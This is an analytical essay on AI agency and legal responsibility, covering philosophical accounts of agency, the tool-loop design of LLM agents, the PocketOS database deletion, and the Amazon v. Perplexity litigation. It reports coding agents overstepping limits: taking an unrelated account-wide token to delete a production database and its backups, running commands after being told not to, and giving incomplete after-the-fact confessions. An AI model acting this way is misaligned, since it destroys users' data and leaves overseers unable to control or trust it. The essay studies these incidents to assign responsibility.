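### Whether any verdict is independent of a frame

Kenton and colleagues concede that their results depend on which variables the experimenter puts in the diagram. If the diagram omits the real goal, for example, the procedure will label one of that goal's causes as the goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that every measurement of agency has this problem. It takes four properties from Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency and argues that checking for each one requires first making a choice that the system itself does not determine. It calls the four choices together a reference frame.

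An agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on how the person is using it. Software has the same ambiguity. If a program uses a neural network to process what it observes, one can draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. Some of the properties researchers use to describe the program, including which policy is best for it, depend on where the boundary is.

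An agent must also be the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings, unlike a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. Testing this formally requires a causal model, and Abel and colleagues quote Kenton and colleagues' admission that the result depends on the variables in the model.

The third property is having goals, but too many possible goals fit any given behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if that were its goal. A rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. The same problem appears in mathematical work on inferring goals from behaviour. A system that values every outcome at zero has no reason to prefer any action, so whatever a system does is consistent with its having no preferences. To rule out implausible goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple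 explanations.

The last property is adaptation, and whether a system has it depends on which changes someone chooses to count. A program that always gives the same output for the same input changes its output when its input changes, but the rule connecting them never changes. It therefore adapts only if a change in output counts.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a precise definition of a frame for later work. They also consider the objection to the first property that choosing a boundary only means choosing which system to ask about. They answer that the other three properties also depend on a frame, so the argument does not need the first.

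Abel and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", which is stronger than their argument supports. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger asleep on a train is moving relative to the track and still relative to the seat. But once the frame is named, there is a right answer, and some frames suit a given purpose better than others. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest Dennett's criterion of usefulness as one possible way. In a legal dispute, each side has a motive to choose the frame that helps it. After the loss of the contract, the programmer could accurately say that the script did exactly what its settings required, and the client could just as accurately say that the firm destroyed a document.

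### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), had already made agency relative to a point of view, which they called a level of abstraction. A level of abstraction is the set of features that an observer chooses to take into account. At a given level, a system is an agent if it has three properties:

- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state
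- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes

Whether the backup script counts as autonomous and adaptable depends on the level at which it is observed. The lawyers at the firm see only their files. At their level, the script is autonomous because it starts by itself at night, and adaptable because one night it deletes a contract that it had left alone the night before, as if it had changed its rules. The programmer can also see the clock that starts the script and the fixed rule for deleting files nobody has opened for a year, so at the programmer's level the script is neither autonomous nor adaptable.

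Floridi and Sanders then define morality, without reference to minds, as a threshold on the features the observer has chosen. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold for the backup script is that no client's file may be left without a copy, then at the lawyers' level the script became evil on one night in March. Moral agents in this sense need no free will or mental states, and they can include animals and organisations. Floridi and Sanders conclude that software can be accountable for good or evil without being responsible for it. By "accountable" they mean roughly that the system was the source of the harm and can be judged morally. This is not accountability as Bovens defines it, since nobody expects the script to justify itself to a forum.

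Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), replied that levels of abstraction that separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to this debate. She starts from a traditional account of action that requires an agent with an internal mental state, an outward event, a causal link from the state to the event, an effect in the world, and somebody whom the effect can help or harm. Computers plausibly meet the last four conditions but fail the first, because the mental state must include an intention to act that arises from the agent's freedom. For example, two people may have the same beliefs and desires about a third, but only one of them picks up a gun. A program that behaves unpredictably is not free in this way, or at least nobody can know that it is.

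This part of the argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that people are free in the required sense, and Johnson admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious. In her other argument, which does not depend on human freedom, a child steps on a landmine years after a battle and dies. Nobody was controlling the mine, and neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child. But the designer had made the mine to explode under pressure, and the soldiers had put it in that field. Johnson concludes that designer, artefact and user all belong in the moral evaluation. She calls computers moral entities, which unlike stones are not neutral, but denies that they are moral agents on their own.

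Johnson applies the same reasoning to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns better techniques as it goes. Its designer and user may eventually not know how it works, but she thinks this does not change the conclusion, because releasing something unpredictable is itself risky behaviour. That is a better answer to the problem of trained models than the majority's test in the Quoine case, which could favour a firm that had never tested its model. However, it does not divide the blame between designer and user. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* assigns the designer full responsibility if a program cannot modify the table of rules that controls it. That seems too strong for the backup script, whose rules were fixed, because the office manager threw away its drive.

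Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody can make an AI system feel remorse. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* goes further, arguing that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame. Companies are a difficulty for this view, because regulators fine them even though they have no feelings of their own. Unlike the backup script, however, a company has money to lose and employees who can feel ashamed.

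### Aims and duties

A test of agency can still produce evidence that matters to a court or regulator, especially about whether a system was steering towards a harm or merely causing it. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a content recommendation system, which may push people towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If developers build it from past data about users, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predicted clicks, and therefore what the system recommends. By their test, the system is influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, even though the diagram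 of the system had looked safe.

A developer who had seen such a result could hardly call the change in opinions an unforeseeable side effect. The result would therefore be evidence of what the developer knew, which matters for blame, but it would not establish what the developer owed to anybody. Suppose the freelance programmer sells the same backup script to two law firms and warns only one of them to clear the log after changing the drive. Both firms ignore the log, and each loses a contract. Every test described here gives the same result for both copies of the script, but the firm that received no warning has a much better case against the programmer.

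## Tool-using language models: the deletion of PocketOS's database

The freelance programmer had written every rule in the script and so could have warned both law firms about the log. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, which takes in text and produces more text according to patterns it learned in training. The model can't delete anything by itself. Companies call it an agent when a second program, the harness, reads the model's output and carries out any commands in it.

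### The loop

The programmer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions of "agent" on Twitter before settling on a short one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and "tools" here are functions that the model can request, such as reading a file or running a command. Calling these functions tools does not imply anything about who is responsible for the results.

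In the sketch below, the notes on the right name whoever controls each line.

```
1  text = instructions + list of tools + task   # developer, deployer, user
2  repeat up to LIMIT times:                    # developer
3      reply = model(text)                      # model maker, by training
4      if reply has no command: show it, stop   # developer
5      if a person must approve and refuses: stop  # developer, deployer, user
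6      result = execute(command)                # developer; outside services
7      text = text + reply + result             # developer
```

The harness first assembles a text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. The model reads this text and writes a reply. If the reply contains a command, the harness executes it, adds the result to the text and gives the longer text back to the model. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a request to fix one bug might lead to reading several files, running the tests, editing the code and running the tests twice more. The loop usually ends when the model replies without a command, but developers often also cap the number of rounds.

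Every line except line 3 is ordinary code that somebody wrote and could rewrite. Line 3 depends on the model's reply. The model maker shaped the model through training but did not choose this reply, and the developer, deployer and user can influence it only by changing the text the model is given.

A run is one trip from line 1 to a stop. The model does not change during a run, so the growing text serves as its short-term memory. OpenAI explains in a post about its agent loop that the harness in Codex, its coding assistant, resends the earlier conversation to the model with every new message. Keeping information after the conversation ends requires an addition, such as tools for saving and reading notes.

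### Three companies, one failed backup

Companies that sell these systems mostly agree that a model running tools in a loop is an agent, but they disagree about what else counts as one. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* divides "agentic systems" into workflows and agents. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the path, and the model performs some of the steps. In an agent, the model directs its own process and chooses which tools to use.

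OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* starts with a broader definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf." It then adds that the model must control the steps and choose among tools, which excludes simple chatbots and programs that only classify text.

Harrison Chase, the head of LangChain, which makes software for building agents, found OpenAI's sentence too vague to be useful. Chase (2025), in *How to think about agent frameworks*, prefers Anthropic's distinction but would rather ask how agentic a system is than whether it is an agent, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Andrew Ng. He reports that most systems in use combine workflows and agents.

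Suppose the law firm's backup fails one night and the office manager wants to know why and to have it put right. The firm could use a language model in three ways:

- Chatbot: the manager pastes the error message into a chat window, the model suggests that the drive is full, and the manager clears some space.
- Fixed steps: a program sends the error message to a model, which must answer "full" or "missing". If the drive is full, the program deletes temporary files and runs the backup again. If the drive is missing, it emails the manager.
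- Loop: the model can run any command on the server, and it keeps going until it reports that the backup works.

| System | Anthropic | OpenAI's one sentence | OpenAI's further conditions | Chase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | not an agent | not an agent | not an agent | hardly agentic |
| Fixed steps | workflow | agent | not an agent | somewhat agentic |
| Loop | agent | agent | agent | very agentic |

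The dispute is about the system with fixed steps. It accomplishes a task for the manager while nobody is watching, so it satisfies OpenAI's one-sentence definition, which is broad enough to include even the original backup script, a program with no language model. But the system fails OpenAI's conditions because its model only picks one of two labels. The venture capital firm Sequoia, after talking to Chase, defined an agent in *“Goldilocks” Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures* as any application that lets a language model control its flow. The system might pass on that definition, since the model's one-word answer determines what happens next.

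These differences affect who made the decisions. With fixed steps, a programmer chose both possible repairs, and a court could ask why the programmer chose them, as the Singapore judges asked about B2C2's fallback price. With the loop, the model might pick a repair that nobody at the firm had considered.

OpenAI's phrase "on your behalf" also brings in the older meaning of "agent" as a representative, which Anthropic's definition avoids. A customer could reasonably read the phrase as a promise of something like loyalty. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* omits it and describes a system that plans, decides and acts "within guardrails set by humans". Willison considers OpenAI the biggest single source of confusion about the word, though a comparison of vendors' definitions by the think tank CSIS shows that the disagreement extends beyond OpenAI. The guardrails in OpenAI's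 descriptions are better read as a hope about how agents will behave than as a condition for being one, since otherwise a system would stop being an agent as soon as it broke a rule.

### Nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, use to manage reservations and payments and track vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, Anysphere's coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

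PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent encountered a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. To do so, it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single "volumeDelete" request, and Railway's servers deleted the volume, which held the production database (the live data of PocketOS's customers) and the volume's backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

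The newest backup PocketOS could find at the time was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He published his account on X while the data was still missing.

Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. Railway keeps separate disaster backups, which its customers do not see, at another site. Crane's post is a good source on the disruption that weekend but is out of date on how much data PocketOS lost.

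In a longer reply on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed the request and the token. He also wrote that someone deleting a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, whereas a request from a program took effect at once. Railway has since given programs the same 48 hours. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic since the recovery.

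### Instructions and access

Crane's claim that the agent broke every safety rule it had is too strong. The main rule that the agent later quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asks for them. A request to delete a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it, though a sensible employee would have seen that the reason for the rule applied even more strongly to a database. Another rule, written in capitals and with an expletive, was never to guess. The agent broke that rule if it assumed without checking that the volume belonged only to the staging environment.

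The agent's access was much broader than its instructions. The token was valid for everything in PocketOS's Railway account, so it permitted the deletion. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's servers treated the request like one from any customer's automated script. In the Recovery Express case, having a company email address did not amount to authority to buy railcars for the company. Likewise, having the token did not mean anybody at PocketOS wanted the volume deleted. But the court could consider whether the seller had been reasonable to trust the buyer, while Railway's servers checked only whether the token was valid.

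Instructions enter the loop at line 1 and can only change how likely the model is to give each reply at line 3, while access limits apply at line 6 whatever the model has written. Crane likewise concluded that system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) are "advisory, not enforcing".

An agent's access can also grow during a run, as it did with the token. PocketOS never gave the agent the token for this task. The agent presumably read the file that contained it, the harness added the contents to the text at line 7, and the model could then copy the token into a command. Any account of what such an agent can do therefore has to include every password in the files it can read.

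OpenAI's guide recommends combining instructions with strict access controls, and rating each tool by how much damage it could do and whether the damage is reversible. These ratings work well for a tool that only issues refunds but badly for one that runs any command, because it can either list the files in a folder or delete a company's database. For a tool like that, the harness has to inspect each command before executing it.

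Such checks can fail too. Crane describes a December 2025 incident in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged this, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee admitted a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that should limit the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. The developer is more clearly to blame for such a bug than for a bad reply from the model, because the developer wrote the code that failed.

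Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace, a project or a single environment, though he admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious. He is right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have helped PocketOS. A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS wanted a token for managing domains, probably including those of its live services. Abdelwahab does not list an ordinary token limited to domains, and the only option he describes with finer permissions is a login system for outside apps.

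### Who chose what

The deletion depended on choices by at least four companies, and different choices at several points would have prevented it or made it harmless.

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Training a model that sometimes guesses when it should stop and ask | Anthropic, as model maker |
| Building a harness that could send the request without a person's approval | Cursor, as application developer |
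| Wording the rule on destructive commands to cover only git | probably Cursor |
| Creating a token for the whole account | PocketOS, as deployer, through a process that Railway designed |
| Leaving the token in a file that the agent could read | PocketOS |
| Deleting at once when a program asked, without confirmation | Railway, as cloud provider |
| Deleting a volume's backups along with it | Railway |
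| Keeping no recent copy of the data outside Railway | PocketOS |
| Asking for a routine task in staging | the user at PocketOS |

By Crane's account, the user did little wrong, since the task did not involve deleting anything. But Crane is rather lenient toward PocketOS as a company, calling the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do, which is a fair excuse given how Railway issued it. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the backups, because by his own account Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them.

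Railway seems to bear the largest share of the responsibility. It already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, so it knew that they might delete data by mistake. Applying the same delay to deletions requested by programs would have made this one harmless, whatever the model wrote, and Railway made that change within days of the deletion.

Cursor's share of the blame is harder to judge. According to documentation Crane quotes, Cursor promises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems, but he does not say whether PocketOS had switched them on or allowed the agent to run commands without approval. If the guardrails were on and did not stop the request, Cursor deserves much more of the blame. Anthropic's share depends on how often its model does things like this compared with other models, which can't be judged from one incident. Crane left the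 model maker's responsibility for a later article.

Public descriptions of the incident often leave out most of these choices. Cooper told ABC that a "rogue customer AI" was to blame. "Rogue" suggests an employee on a frolic, though DeMott holds that a program can never be on one, and "customer" attributes the program to PocketOS. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", and in the next sentence calls it a machine for predicting the next word. Leib's report describes Cursor as Railway's own code editor, which would also make Railway the agent's developer.

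Incident registers have a similar problem. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* names Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers and PocketOS as both deployer and victim. Railway appears only through its products, which are listed among the implicated systems, and an automatic classification gives the main cause as "AI". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in another register, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The agent did cause the deletion, but neither label helps decide who should pay for the disruption to a car rental firm that weekend. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. By the following Tuesday he was praising Cooper for acting fast, and told ABC that he would go on using AI every day.

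### The "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied with a list of failings, including "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as "the agent on the record, in writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises readers to be careful with details that came from the chatbot itself. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that AI systems generate such statements from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far, and do not truly understand the consequences of what they do.

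The confession was another reply generated at line 3. By then the text presumably contained the agent's instructions, its commands and their results, and a question from an unhappy customer. A model can copy a rule from its instructions accurately, so the confession is decent evidence that they included the git rule. Cursor and PocketOS could check the instructions to confirm this. A log of the agent's commands is better evidence of what it did than any later description.

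The confession is much weaker evidence of why the agent did it. Its explanation, that the agent "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging, may be correct or may just be a plausible story produced after a disaster. Any reasoning the model wrote before sending the command would be more useful, because nobody had complained yet. An investigator could also give the model the same record many times, with the question worded differently, and see whether the explanation changed.

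The passage that Crane quotes from the confession also doesn't mention the token, which the agent took from an unrelated file. Taking it was arguably the most alarming thing the agent did, and a person making a full confession would be unlikely to leave it out. Yet the confession lists not reading Railway's documentation as a fault, though no rule that Crane quotes required the agent to read it.

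Other coding agents have produced similar statements. In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. According to Fortune (2025), it "admitted" to running unauthorised commands and panicking when its queries returned nothing. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. If models readily produce statements of remorse when a user confronts them with damage, such a statement is weak evidence of what went wrong in any one case.

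A person's confession is credible partly because people seldom admit to things that will harm them. When Boonen explained his fallback price in the Quoine case, he was describing his own decision, the judges could compare his explanation with the earlier prices he had tried, and his firm stood to lose the money. The model, by contrast, faced no loss from producing a confession.

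## Browser assistants: Amazon v. Perplexity

Railway's servers treated the request that deleted PocketOS's database like a request from any customer's script. Websites are in much the same position, and the web has long used one term, "user agent", for the programs that send them requests. RFC 9110, the HTTP standard for how browsers and websites exchange messages, defines a user agent as any program that starts a request. The term covers browsers, search engine crawlers, command-line tools and scripts that update household appliances. Nobody has to be watching the program, so one that fetches pages at night for someone to read in the morning is as much a user agent as a browser in which a person is clicking links.

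The standard does not give a user agent authority to buy things or a duty of loyalty, although the name suggests a legal representative of the user. A request normally includes a user-agent string, a short text naming the program that sent the request. Each program supplies its own string, so a program identified as an ordinary browser may be something else. Much of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company with its own web browser, is about Perplexity's decision not to send a particular user-agent string.

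### How Comet buys batteries

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional Assistant that can carry out tasks on websites. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, describes Comet as having three parts. The browser and the Assistant run on the user's computer, and the AI systems that choose the Assistant's next action run on Perplexity's servers.

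Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy a pack of batteries there:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's request.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular product.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends the resulting request to Amazon.
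5. Amazon returns a new page, and the process repeats from step 2 until the order is complete.

This is the same kind of loop that PocketOS's agent ran in, except that the model is on the vendor's servers and the user's computer executes the commands. Amazon's servers exchange messages only with the user's computer, and Perplexity never receives the user's Amazon password. When the user logs in, Amazon sends the browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies the user, and the browser includes it in later requests. An order for batteries therefore reaches Amazon from the user's computer with the user's cookie, whether the user or the Assistant clicked the button. A user-agent string identifying the Assistant would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

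### The lawsuit

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store. Amazon later tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Neither worked, and on 4 November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued in the complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), that a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is just as unlawful.

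In a blog post reported by CX Dive, Perplexity answered that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", or to have an assistant or employee act for you. This treats an agent as a representative, which helps Perplexity less than it seems to, because a shop can refuse to admit a customer's personal assistant, and an assistant who goes in anyway is trespassing even if the customer wanted them to. Perplexity won its appeal partly because the judges thought its Assistant was nothing like an employee.

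On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She thought the question was close, but Amazon had not authorised Perplexity, and she held that the users' permission did not change that, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains.

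The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, paused her order about a week later, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. Tung added that much of the case depended on the proper analogy, according to a report of the exchange carried by Stockopedia.

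On 4 August the three judges lifted the injunction. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

After the case returned to the district court, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how its own servers worked. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. If the evidence shows that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's directly, the most important factual claim in the appeal was wrong.

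### "A tool, not a person"

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond what it was authorised to access. It also had to show that Perplexity obtained information this way and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The appeal turned on the word "accessed". The judges took its meaning from *Van Buren v. United States*, a Supreme Court case of 2021, in which accessing a computer meant entering the system or a part of it, such as a folder or database. Their reasoning has three steps:

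1. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person.
2. The Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".
3. The person who accesses Amazon's computers is the user, with the Assistant's help.

The first two steps show only that the Assistant did not break the law, but the defendant was Perplexity, and "whoever" includes companies. The judges cited a definition that lists corporations and companies alongside individuals, as McCarthy notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). If a company flies a drone through a competitor's window to photograph documents, the company is responsible for the intrusion because the drone is a tool. If the Assistant is also a tool, a court still has to decide who was using it, and Perplexity escapes responsibility only because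 the judges decided it was the user.

They reached this conclusion by asking whether Perplexity's own servers communicated with Amazon's, and then whether Perplexity used the Assistant to get in. They answered no to the first question because only the user's browser contacted Amazon. That seems right on the evidence they had. It also answers Judge Tung's analogy, since Comet's users don't hand over the key.

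The judges also answered no to the second question, because receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not "by themselves" amount to entering Amazon's servers. This answer is less convincing. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers are not passive when they direct the Assistant through a customer's account, and the opinion acknowledges that the Assistant "relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers" (quoted in the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). When a user asks for batteries, Perplexity's servers determine what the Assistant clicks. The judges could have found that both the user and Perplexity had accessed the store, since two people can use a tool together.

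The judges' concern about criminal liability supports the result better than their analysis of who entered Amazon's computers. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and under the rule of lenity courts resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in favour of the accused. If Perplexity had entered illegally, the users who asked it to might have been guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress wanted to make criminals of people who shop with a browser assistant.

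The Californian law should have been harder for Perplexity. It forbids both accessing a computer and causing one to be accessed. EFF's brief quotes its definition of access, which includes to "instruct" a computer or "cause input to" it. When Perplexity's servers send the Assistant an instruction to click on "Buy", they cause input to Amazon's computers in any ordinary sense. The judges agreed that the definition was broader than the federal one, but held that the law was still about the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and again decided that this was the user. That decision doesn't explain why Perplexity was not also causing access.

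### The Power Ventures precedent

Judge Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that collected a user's updates from several social networks on one page. With users' consent, it also used their Facebook data to send messages advertising its site, and it continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. The Comet case is similar because in both cases the users agreed, the website objected and the company carried on.

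The judges in Amazon's case distinguished it from the 2016 Power Ventures case because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. The judges also pointed out that the 2016 decision was mostly about authorisation. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the court in that case assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's servers.

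The judges compared Comet with a browser extension from a second case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*. The extension passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers, and a district court had found that it was not accessing Meta's servers. The judges recognised that the Assistant does more than collect data, because its clicks make the browser request new pages. Comet therefore fell somewhere between the two precedents, but the judges grouped it with *BrandTotal* because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

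*Power Ventures* is still good law, so users' consent is not a defence under the CFAA if a company's own computers enter a website after the site's owner has told the company to stay out. That rule did not apply to Perplexity, even though it lacked Amazon's permission, because the judges found that Perplexity had never entered Amazon's website.

### Amazon and its opponents

Amazon's best argument is about disclosure, since it can't apply rules to an assistant it can't recognise. Perplexity refused to identify its Assistant after Amazon had made its objection clear. Amazon compares Comet to a food delivery app, which operates openly and respects a restaurant's decision not to take part. But this comparison assumes that Perplexity is a business dealing with Amazon, which is the point in dispute. If Comet is the customer's own browser, it needs Amazon's consent no more than Chrome does.

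Amazon said that Comet harmed it because the Assistant might not choose the best price or product and because the Assistant created security risks. The judges considered the first complaint abstract and the evidence for the second limited. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that they expected users to hold the Assistant responsible for a worse shopping experience, since the users had chosen to use it. In practice, a user who wants compensation has to seek it from a company rather than from the Assistant.

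Perplexity gave another explanation for the lawsuit, writing in a post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads". Amazon disputed this, according to FindLaw. Both concerns could be real, because a program that goes straight to the batteries skips both the sponsored results and any useful recommendations.

EFF's brief, which Mozilla and three other organisations joined, argued that Congress meant the law to cover computer break-ins. A 1984 House committee report treated the film *War Games*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, as realistic. EFF also pointed out that anyone can view most of Amazon's pages without an account. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit had held that the phrase "without authorization" does not apply to public pages, because nothing blocks access to them. This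 is a good defence of an assistant that compares prices, but a weaker one of an assistant that places orders through a customer's account.

EFF's argument about other software was more persuasive. If a website's objection were enough to make a tool illegal, a website could forbid password managers or the screen readers that blind people use. Both also work on pages inside the user's browser. A screen reader doesn't choose what to buy, but that difference wouldn't matter if the website's permission were all that counted.

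The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union were mainly worried about journalism and research. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they argued that a service that fetches information for a consenting user "stands in the user's shoes" and does not itself act under the CFAA. They cited *Power Ventures* in support, though that decision also held that users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had sent a cease-and-desist letter.

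Their stronger point was that if a letter from a platform could make further access criminal, the platform would be deciding what is a crime, and could send a letter to anyone whose findings it disliked. The Markup, a news organisation, built a browser through which volunteers shared what they saw on Facebook and YouTube, and such a letter might have stopped that project. The brief also cites a survey of 167 researchers, which found that over 100 studies of the social network X had been diverted, stalled or cancelled. More than half of the people interviewed mentioned fear of a lawsuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute later called the ruling "a win for user control". However, the ruling does not prevent claims for breach of contract, which can also frighten researchers.

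### The same purchase from a server at night

The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, and what "access" meant for this Assistant on this website. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, for example under tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and trespass. Cooley's lawyers expect that more autonomy, or direct contact between a vendor's servers and a website, could change the result.

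Suppose a user asks an assistant to order printer paper from Amazon when the price falls below $30, then shuts the laptop. The browser runs on the vendor's servers, which also store the user's login. At three in the morning, the price falls below $30 and the browser places the order. This example changes both where the browser runs and whether the user is present, so the table lists them separately.

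| Browser runs on | User | Who probably "accesses" Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| user's computer | present | the user, as the Ninth Circuit held |
| user's computer | asleep | the user, unless a court gives more weight to autonomy |
| vendor's servers | present | the vendor |
| vendor's servers | asleep | the vendor, and more clearly |

When the browser runs on the vendor's servers, those servers communicate directly with Amazon's, so the case looks like *Power Ventures*. If Amazon has told the vendor to stay out, the user's permission will probably not help the vendor. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers advise companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. A vendor could follow this advice by moving the browser to the user's computer, although the vendor's model would still choose the same clicks and Amazon would receive the same order.

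That makes location a poor test of who is acting. Someone who rents a computer in a data centre and browses Amazon through it is surely the one using the website, even though the requests come from the data centre. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's post, recalls a copyright case about Cablevision's video recording service, in which the court held that customers made the copies because they had pressed the button. A vendor that runs the browser on its own servers would no doubt cite that case. But Cablevision's customers chose each recording, whereas the overnight assistant may choose the brand, the seller and when to buy.

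A better test might be who decided to enter the website. A user who tells Perplexity's assistant to buy paper on Amazon has made that decision, wherever the browser runs, so Perplexity would have a good defence. Its defence would be weaker if the user asked for the cheapest paper from any shop and its model picked Amazon, because the user would have left the decision to Perplexity.

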